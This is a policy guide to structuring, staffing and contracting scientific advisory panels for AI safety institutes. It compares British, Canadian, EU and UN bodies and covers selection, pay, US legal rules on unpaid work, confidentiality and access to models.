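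The group is almost certainly unpaid. Individual members serve in a "voluntary and personal capacity", and the terms set no fee or daily rate. But the terms don't use the word "unpaid" or mention expenses. They also let the secretariat "coordinate any contractual arrangements", which could cover paid work by a member but more probably refers to outside suppliers. Some members may sit ex officio (because of a job they hold), presumably during working hours. An official who copies these terms should add sentences on fees and expenses.

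The ministry provides the group's secretariat, draws up the agenda with the chair and may direct the programme of work. Both the group and the ministry must approve any report before it is published, so the members can agree on a view that the public never sees. This may be acceptable for a panel that gives confidential advice, but an institute that wants a panel to reassure the public should let it publish without permission.

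Standing panels are easy to create but awkward to close, and Canada now has several. The Government of Canada's *Terms of Reference of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence* describes an older voluntary body that meets four to six times a year and already has AI safety research in its mandate. The safety institute's research programme has a separate Research Council, according to *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024), an announcement by the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. The Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group is also supposed to help the institute set research priorities, so it and the Research Council both have a say in them.

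In October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney added a National Council on AI. The Government of Canada expects it to complement the existing bodies, but it will advise on making AI safer, among other subjects. *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role' in new AI advisory council* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Carney will help set its agenda, and that there are also new councils on AI and labour and on AI and culture. Advice from a safety group that reports to one minister may now matter less than advice that reaches the Prime Minister by another route. Bengio sits on the National Council, the Advisory Council and the safety group, which should help them keep track of each other but also means that the government gets advice from the same person through all three.

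Another common failure is a panel that meets only because a meeting is due. Staff present their work and members make intelligent remarks, but no decision depends on what they say. The secretariat can prevent this by putting at least one undecided question on each agenda, such as which of two tests to fund, and by cancelling the meeting if there is no such question.

### The EU panel: part college, part panel

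The EU AI Act Scientific Panel advises the EU's AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission, which appoints them, the panel's 60 experts serve in a personal capacity for 24 months and can be reappointed. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

The panel handles most tasks collectively. For each one, the Commission consults the chair and then picks a rapporteur and two contributors, considering their expertise, availability and any conflicts of interest. Members can say which tasks interest them, but the Commission decides.

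The panel can also send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if members think that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk across the EU. It can prepare an alert without a request from the Commission, but a majority of the whole panel, at least 31 of the 60 experts, has to support it. The AI Office then has two weeks to process the alert. It can close the alert or take measures under the AI Act, such as requesting information from the company.

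The pay rules follow the same division. Under Article 9 of the European Commission's regulation, an expert earns a fee only as rapporteur or contributor on a task the AI Office has requested. An expert who attends every meeting, comments on drafts and spends a week preparing an alert gets only travel costs and perhaps subsistence. If the AI Office then asks the same expert to lead work on an opinion about how to classify a model, the Commission pays a fee. It is less clear whether experts earn a fee for helping a national authority, because the authority makes the request and the AI Office only approves it.

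The unpaid work has no fixed limit in days. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) expects members to attend meetings systematically, help prepare them, comment on documents and answer requests from the chair and secretariat. If the AI Office requested 10 tasks in a year and appointed three experts to each, it would pay at most half of the panel, while the other members could still be busy with unpaid work.

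The arrangement is a sensible way to control costs, and it pays for the work that takes longest. But it pays experts for answering the Commission's questions and not for raising their own. An alert may be the most valuable thing the panel produces, because it covers something nobody in the AI Office thought to ask about. The Commission could fix this by paying members who write an alert that a majority of the panel supports. The vote would stop members from writing alerts for the money.

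The panel could also fail in the way a college does, with most of its 60 members waiting for a task. The AI Office, which the panel advises, provides the secretariat jointly with the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and the panel can adopt its rules of procedure only with the secretariat's agreement. So the panel depends heavily on whether the AI Office wants to use it. It seems to, since the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models and AI systems that help to improve themselves.

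### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) set up the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which serves all member states and does not answer to any one of them. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints the members. Their terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington.

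The United Nations' terms on pay are clearer than Canada's. Its *Open Call for Candidates* describes membership of the panel as "a non-remunerated position". The work is still substantial, since members must commit to taking part in meetings, drafting and reviewing. The panel must produce a report every year, plus shorter briefs on particular subjects if it thinks them necessary. The UN has not set a number of days, but the British government put chairing the International AI Safety Report, a similar review of research, at 26 days a year. An ordinary member of the UN panel should need fewer, but probably more than the five that a British college asks for.

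Three years of unpaid drafting will favour professors at rich universities, even though the General Assembly wanted the panel to be geographically balanced. The resolution encourages states, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily, including for the travel of people from developing countries, and requires the UN to publish the contributions. But the secretariat has to work within the UN's existing resources, so members may get less help with drafting than they need.

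The General Assembly set the panel's broad subject as the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and the members choose what to focus on within it. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and can form working groups. At their first meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres told them to settle their own working methods and priorities within a few months (United Nations, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). Their collective report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but should not tell governments which law to pass.

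An international panel needs the trust of both scientists and governments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such bodies lose authority and wither when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Other scientists will stop taking the panel seriously if its members soften a finding to avoid offending a powerful state, but members who ignore what governments need to know will find that ministers stop reading their reports.

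A yearly report can also be out of date within months because companies release new models so often, although the thematic briefs could help. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference at a review during the session that opens in September 2027, well before the members' three years are up. Members who hope the panel will be renewed will write their second report knowing that this decision is coming.

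### The terms side by side

| Form and example | Who appoints | Length of service | Time per member | Pay | Who sets the questions | Kind of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named adviser (UK) | A minister | Usually under 18 months, plus up to 18 more | From 2 days a year to 1 day a week | Normally expenses only | The minister, in a remit | Individual |
| College (DSIT) | The department | Up to about 18 months, extendable | Up to 5 days a year | Expenses only | Policy teams | Individual |
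| College (UK business department) | The chief scientific adviser | 2 years, renewable | Up to 5 days a year | Expenses only | Policy teams, through the chief scientific adviser's office | Mostly individual |
| Standing panel (Canada) | The innovation minister | 2 years, renewable once | A meeting every 6 to 8 weeks | "Voluntary"; no fee or expenses in the terms | The ministry, with the chair | Collective |
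| International panel (EU) | The European Commission | 24 months, renewable | No fixed number of days | Fees only for rapporteurs and contributors on AI Office tasks; travel repaid | Mostly the Commission; the panel can raise alerts | Groups of three for tasks; majority vote for alerts |
| International panel (UN) | The General Assembly | 3 years | No fixed number of days | No fee | The General Assembly sets the subject, the panel its priorities | Collective |

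### Matching the form to the institute

A new institute should probably start with one or two named advisers and add a small panel within a few months. Its first questions are broad, such as which dangers to test for and whom to hire, and a single well-connected scientist can help with these before the institute has a proper office. The panel can then check that scientist's opinions. Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce announced its advisory board three months after its chair arrived, and Canada's advisory group started three months after its institute did. Eight to ten members are enough, and one official can support them alongside other work.

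A college of experts is a poor first choice because a new institute has too few teams to keep its members busy. A dozen staff with a list of 70 experts would spend more time explaining the institute to the volunteers than learning from them.

The case for a college is stronger once an institute has 100 or more technical staff, because it then has separate teams working on biology, cyber attacks and the behaviour of models, each with narrow questions that only a few people can answer. The British institute may not need its own college, since DSIT has recruited members for AI security to its college and the institute could send its questions there. A large institute would still want a small panel for matters where a joint view is useful, such as how to divide the research budget. For longer work, DSIT also offers a 12-month part-time secondment that places the expert in a policy team.

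For a small state, the most practical arrangement is one scientific adviser supported by a small council. New Zealand has both a Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor and a science and technology council, according to Inside Government's *Key Government science appointments announced*. Scotland's chief scientific adviser also has a standing council, which 11 new members and associate members joined in October 2026, according to the Scottish Science Advisory Council's *New SSAC Members Appointed 2026* (2026). Neither council deals only with AI, which is sensible in a small country because there may not be enough independent AI specialists to fill a separate council. Two or three places on a general council could go to these specialists instead.

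A small government can keep its own adviser for local questions and rely on international panels for much of the rest. The UN panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models (Reuters, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, The Standard). A national college of 71 would make little sense in a small country, because it might include every AI researcher there and leave nobody to check their advice.

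Large and small states also compete for the same people. Besides his roles on the three Canadian bodies, Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and belongs to the EU one. An institute that wants a famous scientist should ask how many similar posts the person already holds. It may get more work from someone less well known.

Whatever its form, the appointment should have an end date and a reason for ending. Canada's AI Strategy Task Force is a good model. The government created it in September 2025 to help prepare a national AI strategy and closed it after publishing the strategy in June 2026. An institute that is unsure whether it needs a permanent panel can appoint one for nine months to answer a single question. If the institute is still asking the members useful questions at the end, it can renew their appointments. Otherwise, it can let the appointments expire.

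## Finding and selecting the scientists

An official can invite scientists directly or advertise the role. An invitation can bring in an adviser within days, but only someone the official already knows about. Advertising takes months and reaches scientists the official doesn't know about.

### Invitation or open call

In an emergency, officials have little choice but to invite scientists. When Covid-19 arrived, the chairs of SAGE quickly brought together experts in medicine, epidemiology, virology and behavioural science, as Hallett described, and the group first met on 22 January 2020. But SAGE recruited through existing networks and professional connections and had no systematic way to ensure it covered enough fields, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's summary, reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). An internal review released by the Inquiry found that the range of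 backgrounds and disciplines increased as the response went on, so the group was probably narrowest in the first weeks, when the government was making some of its most important decisions.

An open call is much slower. The European Commission opened the call for its AI Act panel on 16 June 2025 and closed it on 14 September, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. It announced the members on 1 June 2026, almost a year after the call opened, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. By the time the members arrive, the skills an institute advertised for may not be the ones it needs most.

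The open call is fairer, since it gives unknown scientists a chance and lets the official show why each adviser was chosen. It still favours people who have time to apply and are good at describing their achievements. Some of the best candidates never apply, because they already have more requests than they can handle.

Combining open advertising with nominations helps. In 2021 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which then handled digital policy, advertised for its college of experts and also invited nominations from key groups. The department's chief scientific adviser, director of analysis and other officials then reviewed the proposed list and challenged the reasons for each choice (DCMS, 2021). An institute that copies this should make nominees fill in the same form as other applicants.

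A new institute that starts with one or two invited advisers can run an open call for its panel while they are at work.

### The steps of a selection

The official should decide what the institute needs before anyone suggests a name. Under the UK Government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), the chair, the secretariat and the chief scientific adviser agree on the skills a committee needs before they recruit. The secretariat keeps a record of those skills so that the membership stays balanced.

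The best starting point for an institute is a list of what its staff don't know. An institute that wants a panel of eight might have plenty of machine-learning engineers, but nobody who has run a trial with human participants or worked in a high-security biology laboratory. It would then know what experience to look for in two of the eight members. The European Commission listed eight areas of expertise in its call, including the theft of models, deceptive behaviour by models and ways to measure the computing power used in training. Another institute could check its own list against the Commission's to find gaps it has missed.

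The institute then publishes its criteria, along with the length of the term, the expected number of days and any fee. Every essential criterion excludes people, so the list should be short. The Commission asked for a PhD or equivalent experience. Accepting equivalent experience is important in AI. Nitarshan Rajkumar, for example, joined DSIT before finishing a PhD. An online information session also helps candidates who know no one in the department. DSIT held one a month before its deadline, and the Department for Business and Trade held one about two weeks before its own.

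Two people should read each application and score it separately. DSIT's readers were policy and analytical leads, who know what the department needs but may not be able to tell whether an AI research result is impressive. An institute can pair one such official with a member of its technical staff. DSIT assessed people mainly on a CV and a statement of up to 500 words, and could also hold informal interviews. The business department normally holds no formal interviews. A 20-minute call with each finalist would still be worthwhile, because much of the role is explaining things to officials on calls.

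The institute needs each finalist's declaration of interests before it chooses. The Commission required one with every application, covering five years of jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and research funding, and said it would reject any applicant who left the form incomplete. The European Food Safety Authority, which also relies on panels of outside scientists, scheduled a separate stage for declarations after evaluating the applications. That stage ran from July to November 2023 (Kriz, 2023, *Update on the call for the selection of the members*). The Commission's method saves time later but requires every unsuccessful applicant to fill in a long form. A small institute could ask all applicants whether they work for or advise an AI company, and send the full form only to finalists.

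Appointing the highest scorers can produce a poor panel. If the top eight are all machine-learning academics, their expertise will duplicate that of the institute's staff. The Department for Business and Trade uses a "portfolio approach", also considering what each candidate would add to the balance of the college. An institute can do this by setting a minimum score and then filling each gap with the best candidate who meets that score.

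The advisers' opinions should be balanced too. An institute that worries about losing control of AI systems should appoint at least one person who thinks the danger is exaggerated and can argue this from evidence. It could ask every applicant to explain in a hundred words which well-known AI test they trust least and why, which would probably reveal more about them than a list of prizes.

The last step is to record the good candidates who weren't selected. The European Commission keeps a reserve list of everyone who met its criteria but didn't get a place on the panel. The list lasts as long as the panel's term, and the Commission looks there first for replacements. An AI safety institute is likely to need such a list, because AI companies will sometimes hire its advisers.

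### What an open call costs

Open calls for expert advisers attract far more applicants than there are places. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the UN panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates. The UN's International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates. The European Food Safety Authority reported 1,529 applicants from 70 countries for its 2024 panels. It appointed 180, according to Food Safety Magazine's *EFSA appoints 180 new experts to scientific panels for 5-year term*.

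| Body | Applicants | Places | Share appointed | Time from deadline to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT college | Nearly 1,200 | 71 | About 6% | 5 months, to the launch |
| UN panel | More than 2,600 | 40 | About 1.5% | 3.5 months |
| EU food safety panels | 1,529 | 180 | About 12% | 11 months |

A low acceptance rate shows that many people wanted the role, but it is weak evidence that the officials chose well. Having many applications to read may even make it harder to choose well, because tired readers tend to fall back on job titles and famous universities.

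The main burden is reading time. If two people each spend 20 minutes on every application, 1,200 applications would take 800 hours, or about 107 working days of seven and a half hours. The 20 minutes is an assumption, but it seems reasonable for reading a CV and a 500-word statement and writing a short note on the score. DSIT's college can give at most 355 days of advice a year, so the sift would take nearly a third as many days as the first year's advice. The UN's 2,600 applications would take about 231 days, more than a full working year for one official.

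To save time, the business department sifts on CVs alone if many people apply. If one reader spent five minutes on each of 1,200 CVs and passed 300 to the full process, the total would fall to 300 hours, or 40 days. But nearly all the saving would come from rejecting people who might be suitable. At the food safety authority, 1,264 of the 1,529 applicants were eligible, about 83%. If DSIT's applicants were similar and the CV sift removed only the ineligible ones, it would save about five days.

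Applying also takes up scientists' time. If each of DSIT's applicants spent two hours on the form, they spent about 320 working days in total, almost as much time as the college can give in a year. Most of them got nothing in return, not even feedback, which DSIT promised only to people it interviewed or assessed.

A narrower call takes less of everyone's time. An institute that advertises four specific gaps might get 100 applications, which would take about nine working days to read at the same rate. Hallett recommended regular open calls to refresh SAGE's register of experts. The UK Government worried about the number of applicants and the work of assessing them, and it will explore options ranging from full open calls to targeted ones for missing expertise.

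### Limits on nationality and affiliation

International panels can't ignore where scientists come from, as SAGE does, because governments want to see their own citizens among the members.

The EU panel must have between one and three nationals from each of 30 countries: the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. At least 48 of its 60 experts (four-fifths) must come from those countries. The minimum of one does not apply if a country has no suitable applicant, or if meeting it would leave an important subject uncovered.

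In the European Commission's published list of members, every country except Liechtenstein has at least one member. Seven have the maximum of three: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden. Eleven members, out of a maximum of 12, come from elsewhere, including two each from Britain, Canada and the United States.

The rule gives small states a place on the panel, and probably makes it easier for national authorities to find an expert who knows their language and institutions. But it also excludes a fourth German specialist, even one much stronger than the only suitable applicant from a smaller country. Seven countries are at the limit, so the Commission may well have turned away people it would otherwise have appointed.

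The United Nations allowed no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation, so the 40 members must represent at least 20 nationalities. The rule leaves at most four places for citizens of the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading AI systems.

A scientist's nationality is also a poor guide to their employer. The UN's AI panel includes a French research director at Google DeepMind and an Ethiopian scientist at a Microsoft laboratory, according to Malay Mail's *UN assembles first global AI panel, tapping Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The limit on affiliation is useful because a panel with 40 nationalities could still draw heavily on a few large companies.

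DSIT broadly limited its college to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and certain Europeans and Turks. Most Americans would not qualify, even if they had worked at a British university for years. The business department instead expects members to have a tie to an organisation based in Britain. This suits AI better because AI researchers often move between countries. An institute with a panel of eight could also limit itself to two members from any one university, company or research group.

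In the EU, the Commission also prefers the candidate from the underrepresented gender when two are equally qualified. Exact ties are probably rare, so the mix of applicants matters more. The British code sets a goal of half women and includes an instruction for departments to advertise where underrepresented groups will see the notice.

### Why the same names recur

In 1968, the sociologist Robert Merton described how, when two scientists do comparable work, the better-known one tends to get more of the credit, and with it the funding and attention that make the next success easier. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have plenty receive more.

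Advisory posts seem to follow the same pattern. DSIT's essential criteria included national or international recognition and experience of advisory work. Serving on one panel gives a scientist that experience and makes them better known. An equally able scientist who has never advised anyone fails the experience requirement and has no obvious way to start. Choosing a famous professor is also safer for officials, since few people will blame them for it. This helps explain why Yoshua Bengio is on both the UN and EU panels.

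Fame is some evidence of ability, and experienced advisers need less help understanding how a ministry works. One or two such scientists would strengthen a panel of eight. But if they fill most of the places, the institute will mainly hear views it could have read in their published work.

The simplest way to widen the pool is to make advisory experience desirable rather than essential, and to test the skill directly. Each applicant could write a one-page criticism of a published AI test, and the secretariat could remove the names before anyone scores it. Scorers may still recognize some applicants because the field is so small, but this should help people from less famous universities.

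The institute could also keep two of the eight places for researchers in the first ten years of their careers. Anyone who declines an invitation could suggest two people who have never advised a government. Under the British code, a committee can bring in an extra expert for a short project through a simplified appointment, which is an easy way to try out a newcomer. Under the same code, no member should expect automatic reappointment, so places do become free.

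### Signs of a poor selection

Any one of these signs can have an innocent explanation, especially in a country with few AI researchers, but several together suggest that the institute should run the selection again.

- The secretariat can't say which gap each member fills.
- The criteria fit one person suspiciously well, or an official wrote them after the minister had chosen a name.
- Half the members have worked in the same two laboratories, or with the chair.
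- All the members held the same view of how dangerous advanced AI is before they joined.
- The department announced the names before it had read the declarations of interests.
- Nobody recorded why the unsuccessful finalists lost.
- The minister reappoints everyone when the term ends.

Outsiders can check some of these for the EU panel, because the Commission publishes the panel members' biographies and declarations. The reasons for rejecting a finalist aren't open to outsiders, so an auditor or a parliamentary committee would have to ask for them.

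## Setting legal status, confidentiality and access

An institute has to settle its advisers' legal status before they start work. In the United States, an agency that accepts free work without the right paperwork breaks federal law, even if everyone involved agrees to it. British departments need much less paperwork, which makes it easier to leave out terms that matter later, such as who pays if someone sues an adviser.

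### Why free work can be unlawful

The Antideficiency Act bars American agencies from spending money that Congress has not given them. One of its rules, which dates from 1884, also bars them from accepting "voluntary services", except in emergencies that threaten life or property. The concern is that volunteers may later ask for wages, leaving the agency with a debt that Congress never approved.

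The US Treasury broke this rule with four people, according to *Department of the Treasury--Acceptance of Voluntary Services* (2014), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress. Between February 2010 and April 2011, the Treasury's Office of International Affairs took on the four without pay for about four to fourteen months each. One analysed how projects performed in a global food security programme, and one helped prepare for the annual meeting of the Inter-American Development Bank. Three of the four wrote daily briefings on European financial markets. The Treasury did not appoint any of them to a federal post, and none qualified under a separate law that lets some students volunteer.

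In December 2012, the Treasury's inspector general asked GAO for a ruling. The Treasury admitted that it had no written waivers, but argued that the four had given "binding oral waivers". Its own staff also stated that the four had offered to work without expecting payment, but they wrote these statements only after Treasury officials discovered the arrangement.

GAO rejected both the oral waivers and the late statements, ruling that only a written document signed before the work starts gives the government enough protection against a later claim. It found that the Treasury had violated the Act and should report the violation. The decision does not mention a pay claim from any of the four, so the risk of a claim was enough to establish a violation.

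A valid pay waiver has to contain two things:

1. a statement that the person offers the services without expecting payment; and
2. an explicit waiver of any future claim against the government for pay.

An adviser can agree to work unpaid and waive later claims in one sentence: "I offer these services without expectation of payment, and I waive any future claim against the government for pay for them." The adviser should sign and date it before doing any work, including reading the first paper.

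Agencies need a waiver of payment from unpaid advisers even in an emergency. In 2008, patients in the United States had severe reactions to contaminated heparin, a blood thinner. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) orally asked two outside scientists to help identify the contaminant and did not get waivers. It later relied on the emergency exception. GAO's *FDA Response to Heparin Contamination* found that an emergency can make it lawful to accept the work, but that the government may then owe money for it. A simple letter would have been enough, and the FDA had time to write one because the scientists worked for several weeks.

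One of the two scientists also brought in a drug company, which put about 30 staff on the problem for up to three months. The FDA had no waiver from the company either. An AI institute could easily make the same mistake if a professor passed part of a review to graduate students. The agreement should require advisers to ask before involving anyone else, and the institute should keep a blank waiver ready for emergencies.

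### Which posts can be unpaid

A signed waiver does not by itself let an agency accept unpaid work if the law fixes the pay for the job. In early 1959, a group of civilians in Miami signed waivers and volunteered to do clerical work at an Air Force reserve centre, but the Air Force sent them away after about a month. GAO agreed in *B-139261, June 26, 1959* (1959) that the Air Force could not accept their help, because the law normally set the pay for such jobs and the Air Force had no authority to fill them without pay. The reasoning, which goes back to the 1901 Supreme Court case *Glavey v. United States*, is that if employees could waive a salary set by Congress, agencies could press them to do so.

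The Justice Department has a two-part test for unpaid posts. Office of Legal Counsel's *Appointment of Uncompensated Special Attorneys Under 28 U.S.C. § 515* (2012) applied it to a plan to hire up to about 42 unpaid lawyers:

1. The person must serve in an official capacity, under a regular appointment.
2. The law must allow the post to be unpaid. It does if Congress has set no minimum pay, in which case the agency can set the pay at zero.

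The Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, approved both parts and strongly advised the department to have those serving without pay agree to it in writing. It treats this agreement as a precaution, while the Government Accountability Office (GAO) treats it as a requirement. An institute should satisfy both bodies by making a proper appointment and getting the written agreement.

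The most useful appointment for an AI safety institute is probably as an expert or consultant, for which Congress has set no minimum pay. In *Employment Status of “Volunteers” Connected with Federal Advisory Committees*, Olson (1982) advised that the Commerce Department, which houses the American AI institute, could use unpaid consultants on a presidential task force. Their work had to be temporary or occasional and purely advisory, and each consultant had to understand that the government would not pay them.

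Under these limits, an unpaid consultant can criticise the plan for a test of a new model, but the institute should not use the consultant to fill an empty staff post and run the test. Some work is also "inherently governmental", which means only a federal employee may do it.

An agency can also sign a no-cost contract, under which it owes the contractor nothing. Some bodies have their own law that lets them accept volunteers. Temporary organisations have one, according to GAO's *DOGE Information on Personnel and Ethics Activities* (2026). An official should ask the institute's lawyers which law the institute is relying on and name it in the appointment letter.

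### Special government employees and the counting of days

A scientist appointed by an American agency for a few days a year is usually a special government employee. Congress created this status in 1962 because the ethics laws, written for full-time officials, were driving away outside experts. One of those laws makes it a crime for an ordinary federal employee to take a salary from someone else for government work. Special government employees are exempt, so a university can keep paying a professor who spends a day at the institute.

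The agency must estimate in advance, and in good faith, how many days the adviser will serve over the next 365. If the estimate is 130 or fewer, the status holds for the whole year, even if the adviser ends up working more days. After that year, the agency must make a new estimate that takes the first year into account. If the estimate is above 130, the adviser counts as a regular employee under the conflict-of-interest laws, even if unpaid.

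A second limit applies once the adviser has actually served more than 60 days in a year. Some ethics rules then become stricter, including limits on representing other people in dealings with the government.

Cusick (2007), then head of the Office of Government Ethics, explained in *Counting Days of Service for Special Government Employees* that part of a day counts as a whole day, and that weekends count too. But small amounts of unpaid work don't count, such as filling in forms, a five-minute email or 15 minutes of reading at home. A day with many such emails probably does count. Any day for which the adviser claims pay counts, however short the work.

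Paying an adviser for short emails can push them past the 60-day limit. Suppose an unpaid adviser attends meetings on 12 days, reviews test plans on 20 others and sends one short email on each of 60 more. Only the 32 days of meetings and reviews count. If the institute paid for the emails, all 92 days would count. Advisers should keep a simple log of dates and tasks, because it is hard to remember months later which days involved more than an email.

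Not all outside advisers have this status. Olson distinguished experts, whom an agency consults for their own judgement, from representatives, who speak for an organisation. The conflict-of-interest laws apply to experts but not to representatives, because representatives are expected to take a side. An institute that invites someone from an AI company should state in writing whether that person is an expert or a representative.

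### When a group becomes a federal advisory committee

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally applies when an agency sets up or uses a group to get advice and at least one member is not a regular federal employee. It would normally cover a panel of unpaid professors. The Act requires balanced viewpoints and public meetings, as S&P Global's *Environmental groups challenge climate study used to justify endangerment finding repeal* (2025) noted. An agency can close a meeting for certain reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, and would often need to do so for an AI safety panel.

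The Energy Department lost a case under the Act in September 2025. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had picked five scientists for a Climate Working Group, which published a report in July 2025 that questioned how severe global warming is. Two environmental groups sued. The government argued that the Act didn't apply because the scientists had met only to "exchange facts or information". Judge William Young rejected that argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025).

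The Justice Department eventually stopped contesting the claim, and Young gave the Energy Department two weeks to hand over the group's records (E&E News, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*). In January 2026 the judge declared that the group was a federal advisory committee and had not been exempt (Bloomberg Government, *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares*, 2026). The judgment covers the department, Wright and the working group, according to a statement by the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the plaintiffs (*Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law*, 2026). Scientists who join an informal group can therefore find their work, and perhaps their emails, at the centre of a lawsuit.

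The Act generally does not cover requests for individual opinions, so a college of experts whose members answer separately raises fewer problems than a panel. But if an official calls five members into a series of meetings and asks for a joint recommendation, the institute may have created an advisory committee without realizing it. The official should ask the lawyers before the first meeting, since a court may later order the institute to release whatever the group wrote.

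### The lighter British route

Britain has no equivalent of the American ban on voluntary services, so a department can state that a role is unpaid. The Department for Business and Trade asks members of its college of experts to sign a memorandum of understanding and pass the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, a basic check of identity, right to work, recent employment and criminal record that is less thorough than a security clearance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology uses the same standard for its own college and adds a social media check, according to its *College of Experts privacy notice*.

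The business department's members must follow its policies on gifts and hospitality. They must also tell the chief scientific adviser's office before they take a new post that could affect the role, or if they plan to accept a prominent position in a political party. Government Skills forbids its members to use their college for lobbying.

A memorandum of understanding is quick to arrange and seems proportionate for someone who comments on a few papers a year. But it often isn't a binding contract, and the two sides may disagree later about what they promised. The business department's terms add to the confusion by listing "breaches of the contract" as grounds for ending membership. For an adviser who will see an unreleased AI model, an institute should use a signed agreement that states which duties are legally binding.

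### Tasks, time and expenses

Besides the remit, the agreement should set a maximum number of days and specify whether the adviser can refuse a task. The *Terms and Conditions* of the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body, include a good rule for its unpaid experts. The organisation doesn't have to offer any work and the expert doesn't have to accept it, but an expert who accepts a task has to deliver it. This protects a busy scientist from too many requests and lets the official know which answers to count on.

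The agreement needs to specify who books travel, what the spending limit is and how soon the institute repays expenses. An unpaid adviser shouldn't have to pay £400 upfront for a train and a hotel. The agreement should also cover other costs, such as a secure laptop.

### Confidentiality and freedom to publish

Scientists build their careers on publishing, so a vague confidentiality rule can harm them more than working unpaid does. Government Skills tells members to treat all papers in the strictest confidence unless it agrees otherwise, but also promises to be clear about what they can share. The science department, DSIT, is stricter with its panel on children's lives online. Its *Terms of reference for the Growing Up in the Online World* (2026) makes the panel's outputs "OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE" by default, a marking for information that could do harm if it leaked. The panel can't publish independent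 reports, and members may not share its discussions without authorisation.

Those terms may suit a four-month panel that advises on a pending policy decision. They would be a poor model for an AI safety institute, because they leave unclear whether members can criticise the resulting policy in their own names. Many good scientists would refuse the role, and those who accepted might be the least likely to object.

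The business department's rule is milder. Members should "consult" its office when they publish something that people could link to the department or its policies. The terms give no deadline for the office to reply and don't specify what happens if it objects.

A better rule would give the institute 10 working days to check a draft for confidential information only. If it doesn't reply in time, the adviser can publish. The agreement should state that advisers may criticise the institute, the government and AI companies, as long as they use only public information and don't claim to speak for the institute.

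Advisers should also provide a dated list of their current research projects when they start. A professor who already studies how to get past a chatbot's safeguards, for example, might then see the institute's secret results on the same subject. Without the list, the professor might struggle to show that a later paper used none of those results.

The duty of confidentiality should have an end date where possible. Advisers might keep details of a model's weakness secret until the company has fixed it, and a draft report secret until the institute publishes it. Information that could help someone build a weapon should stay secret indefinitely. EU panel members sign a declaration of confidentiality, and the EU's treaty rule on professional secrecy still binds them after they leave.

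### Access to unreleased models and company data

An adviser's signature doesn't give the institute the right to share a company's secrets. The EU has the most detailed public rules on this. They apply when the 60-member scientific panel needs information from a company that makes a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission laid down this procedure:

1. The rapporteur for a task gets the backing of at least a third of the panel. That is 20 members if all 60 places are full.
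2. The rapporteur sends the AI Office a request that names the experts who will use the information and gives the purpose. It has to show that the task is impossible without the information, and that the request covers no more than the task needs.
3. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete request to decide whether it is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it refuses, it has to give reasons.
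4. If the AI Office agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which then asks the company for the information.
5. Before seeing anything, the rapporteur declares that the experts will use the information only for the stated purpose, and describes how they will keep it safe. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.
6. The rapporteur and the two contributors get access through a secure system for a limited time. They can ask for an extension if they justify it.

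These rules have several strengths. The company learns who will see its data and why, and the panel gets a written answer if the AI Office refuses a request. The AI Office must also regularly report the requests it receives and its decisions to the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Board should therefore notice a pattern of refusals.

The procedure is slow, though. The rapporteur first has to persuade up to 19 colleagues, then the AI Office has to decide, and then the company needs time to answer. For a model that comes out next week, the information would almost certainly arrive too late.

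It also concentrates knowledge in three people. If they find something alarming, most of the members who vote on a formal alert may have to rely on a summary. The AI Office could reduce this problem by letting the three show key passages to the chair and a few other members under the same safeguards.

The procedure covers documents and information but not use of the model itself. For model access, the Commission can appoint a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf, but it must first check whether this would compromise the expert's other work for the panel.

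In Britain, the institute's voluntary agreement with each company largely determines what an outside adviser can see. The institute should ask for a clause on outside advisers before it needs one. The clause could give the company a few days to object to a named person on grounds of security or competition, giving its reasons in writing. The company should not be able to object to the person's opinions, because it could then keep out its best-informed critics.

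Most advisers don't need access to the model. A statistician can judge a test from its plan and an anonymized table of results. A biologist may need to read 50 of the model's answers, but can do so at the institute's office on a computer that blocks copying. The institute should give direct access only to advisers who need to experiment with the model, and should log each session and close the account the same day.

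### Lawsuits and harassment

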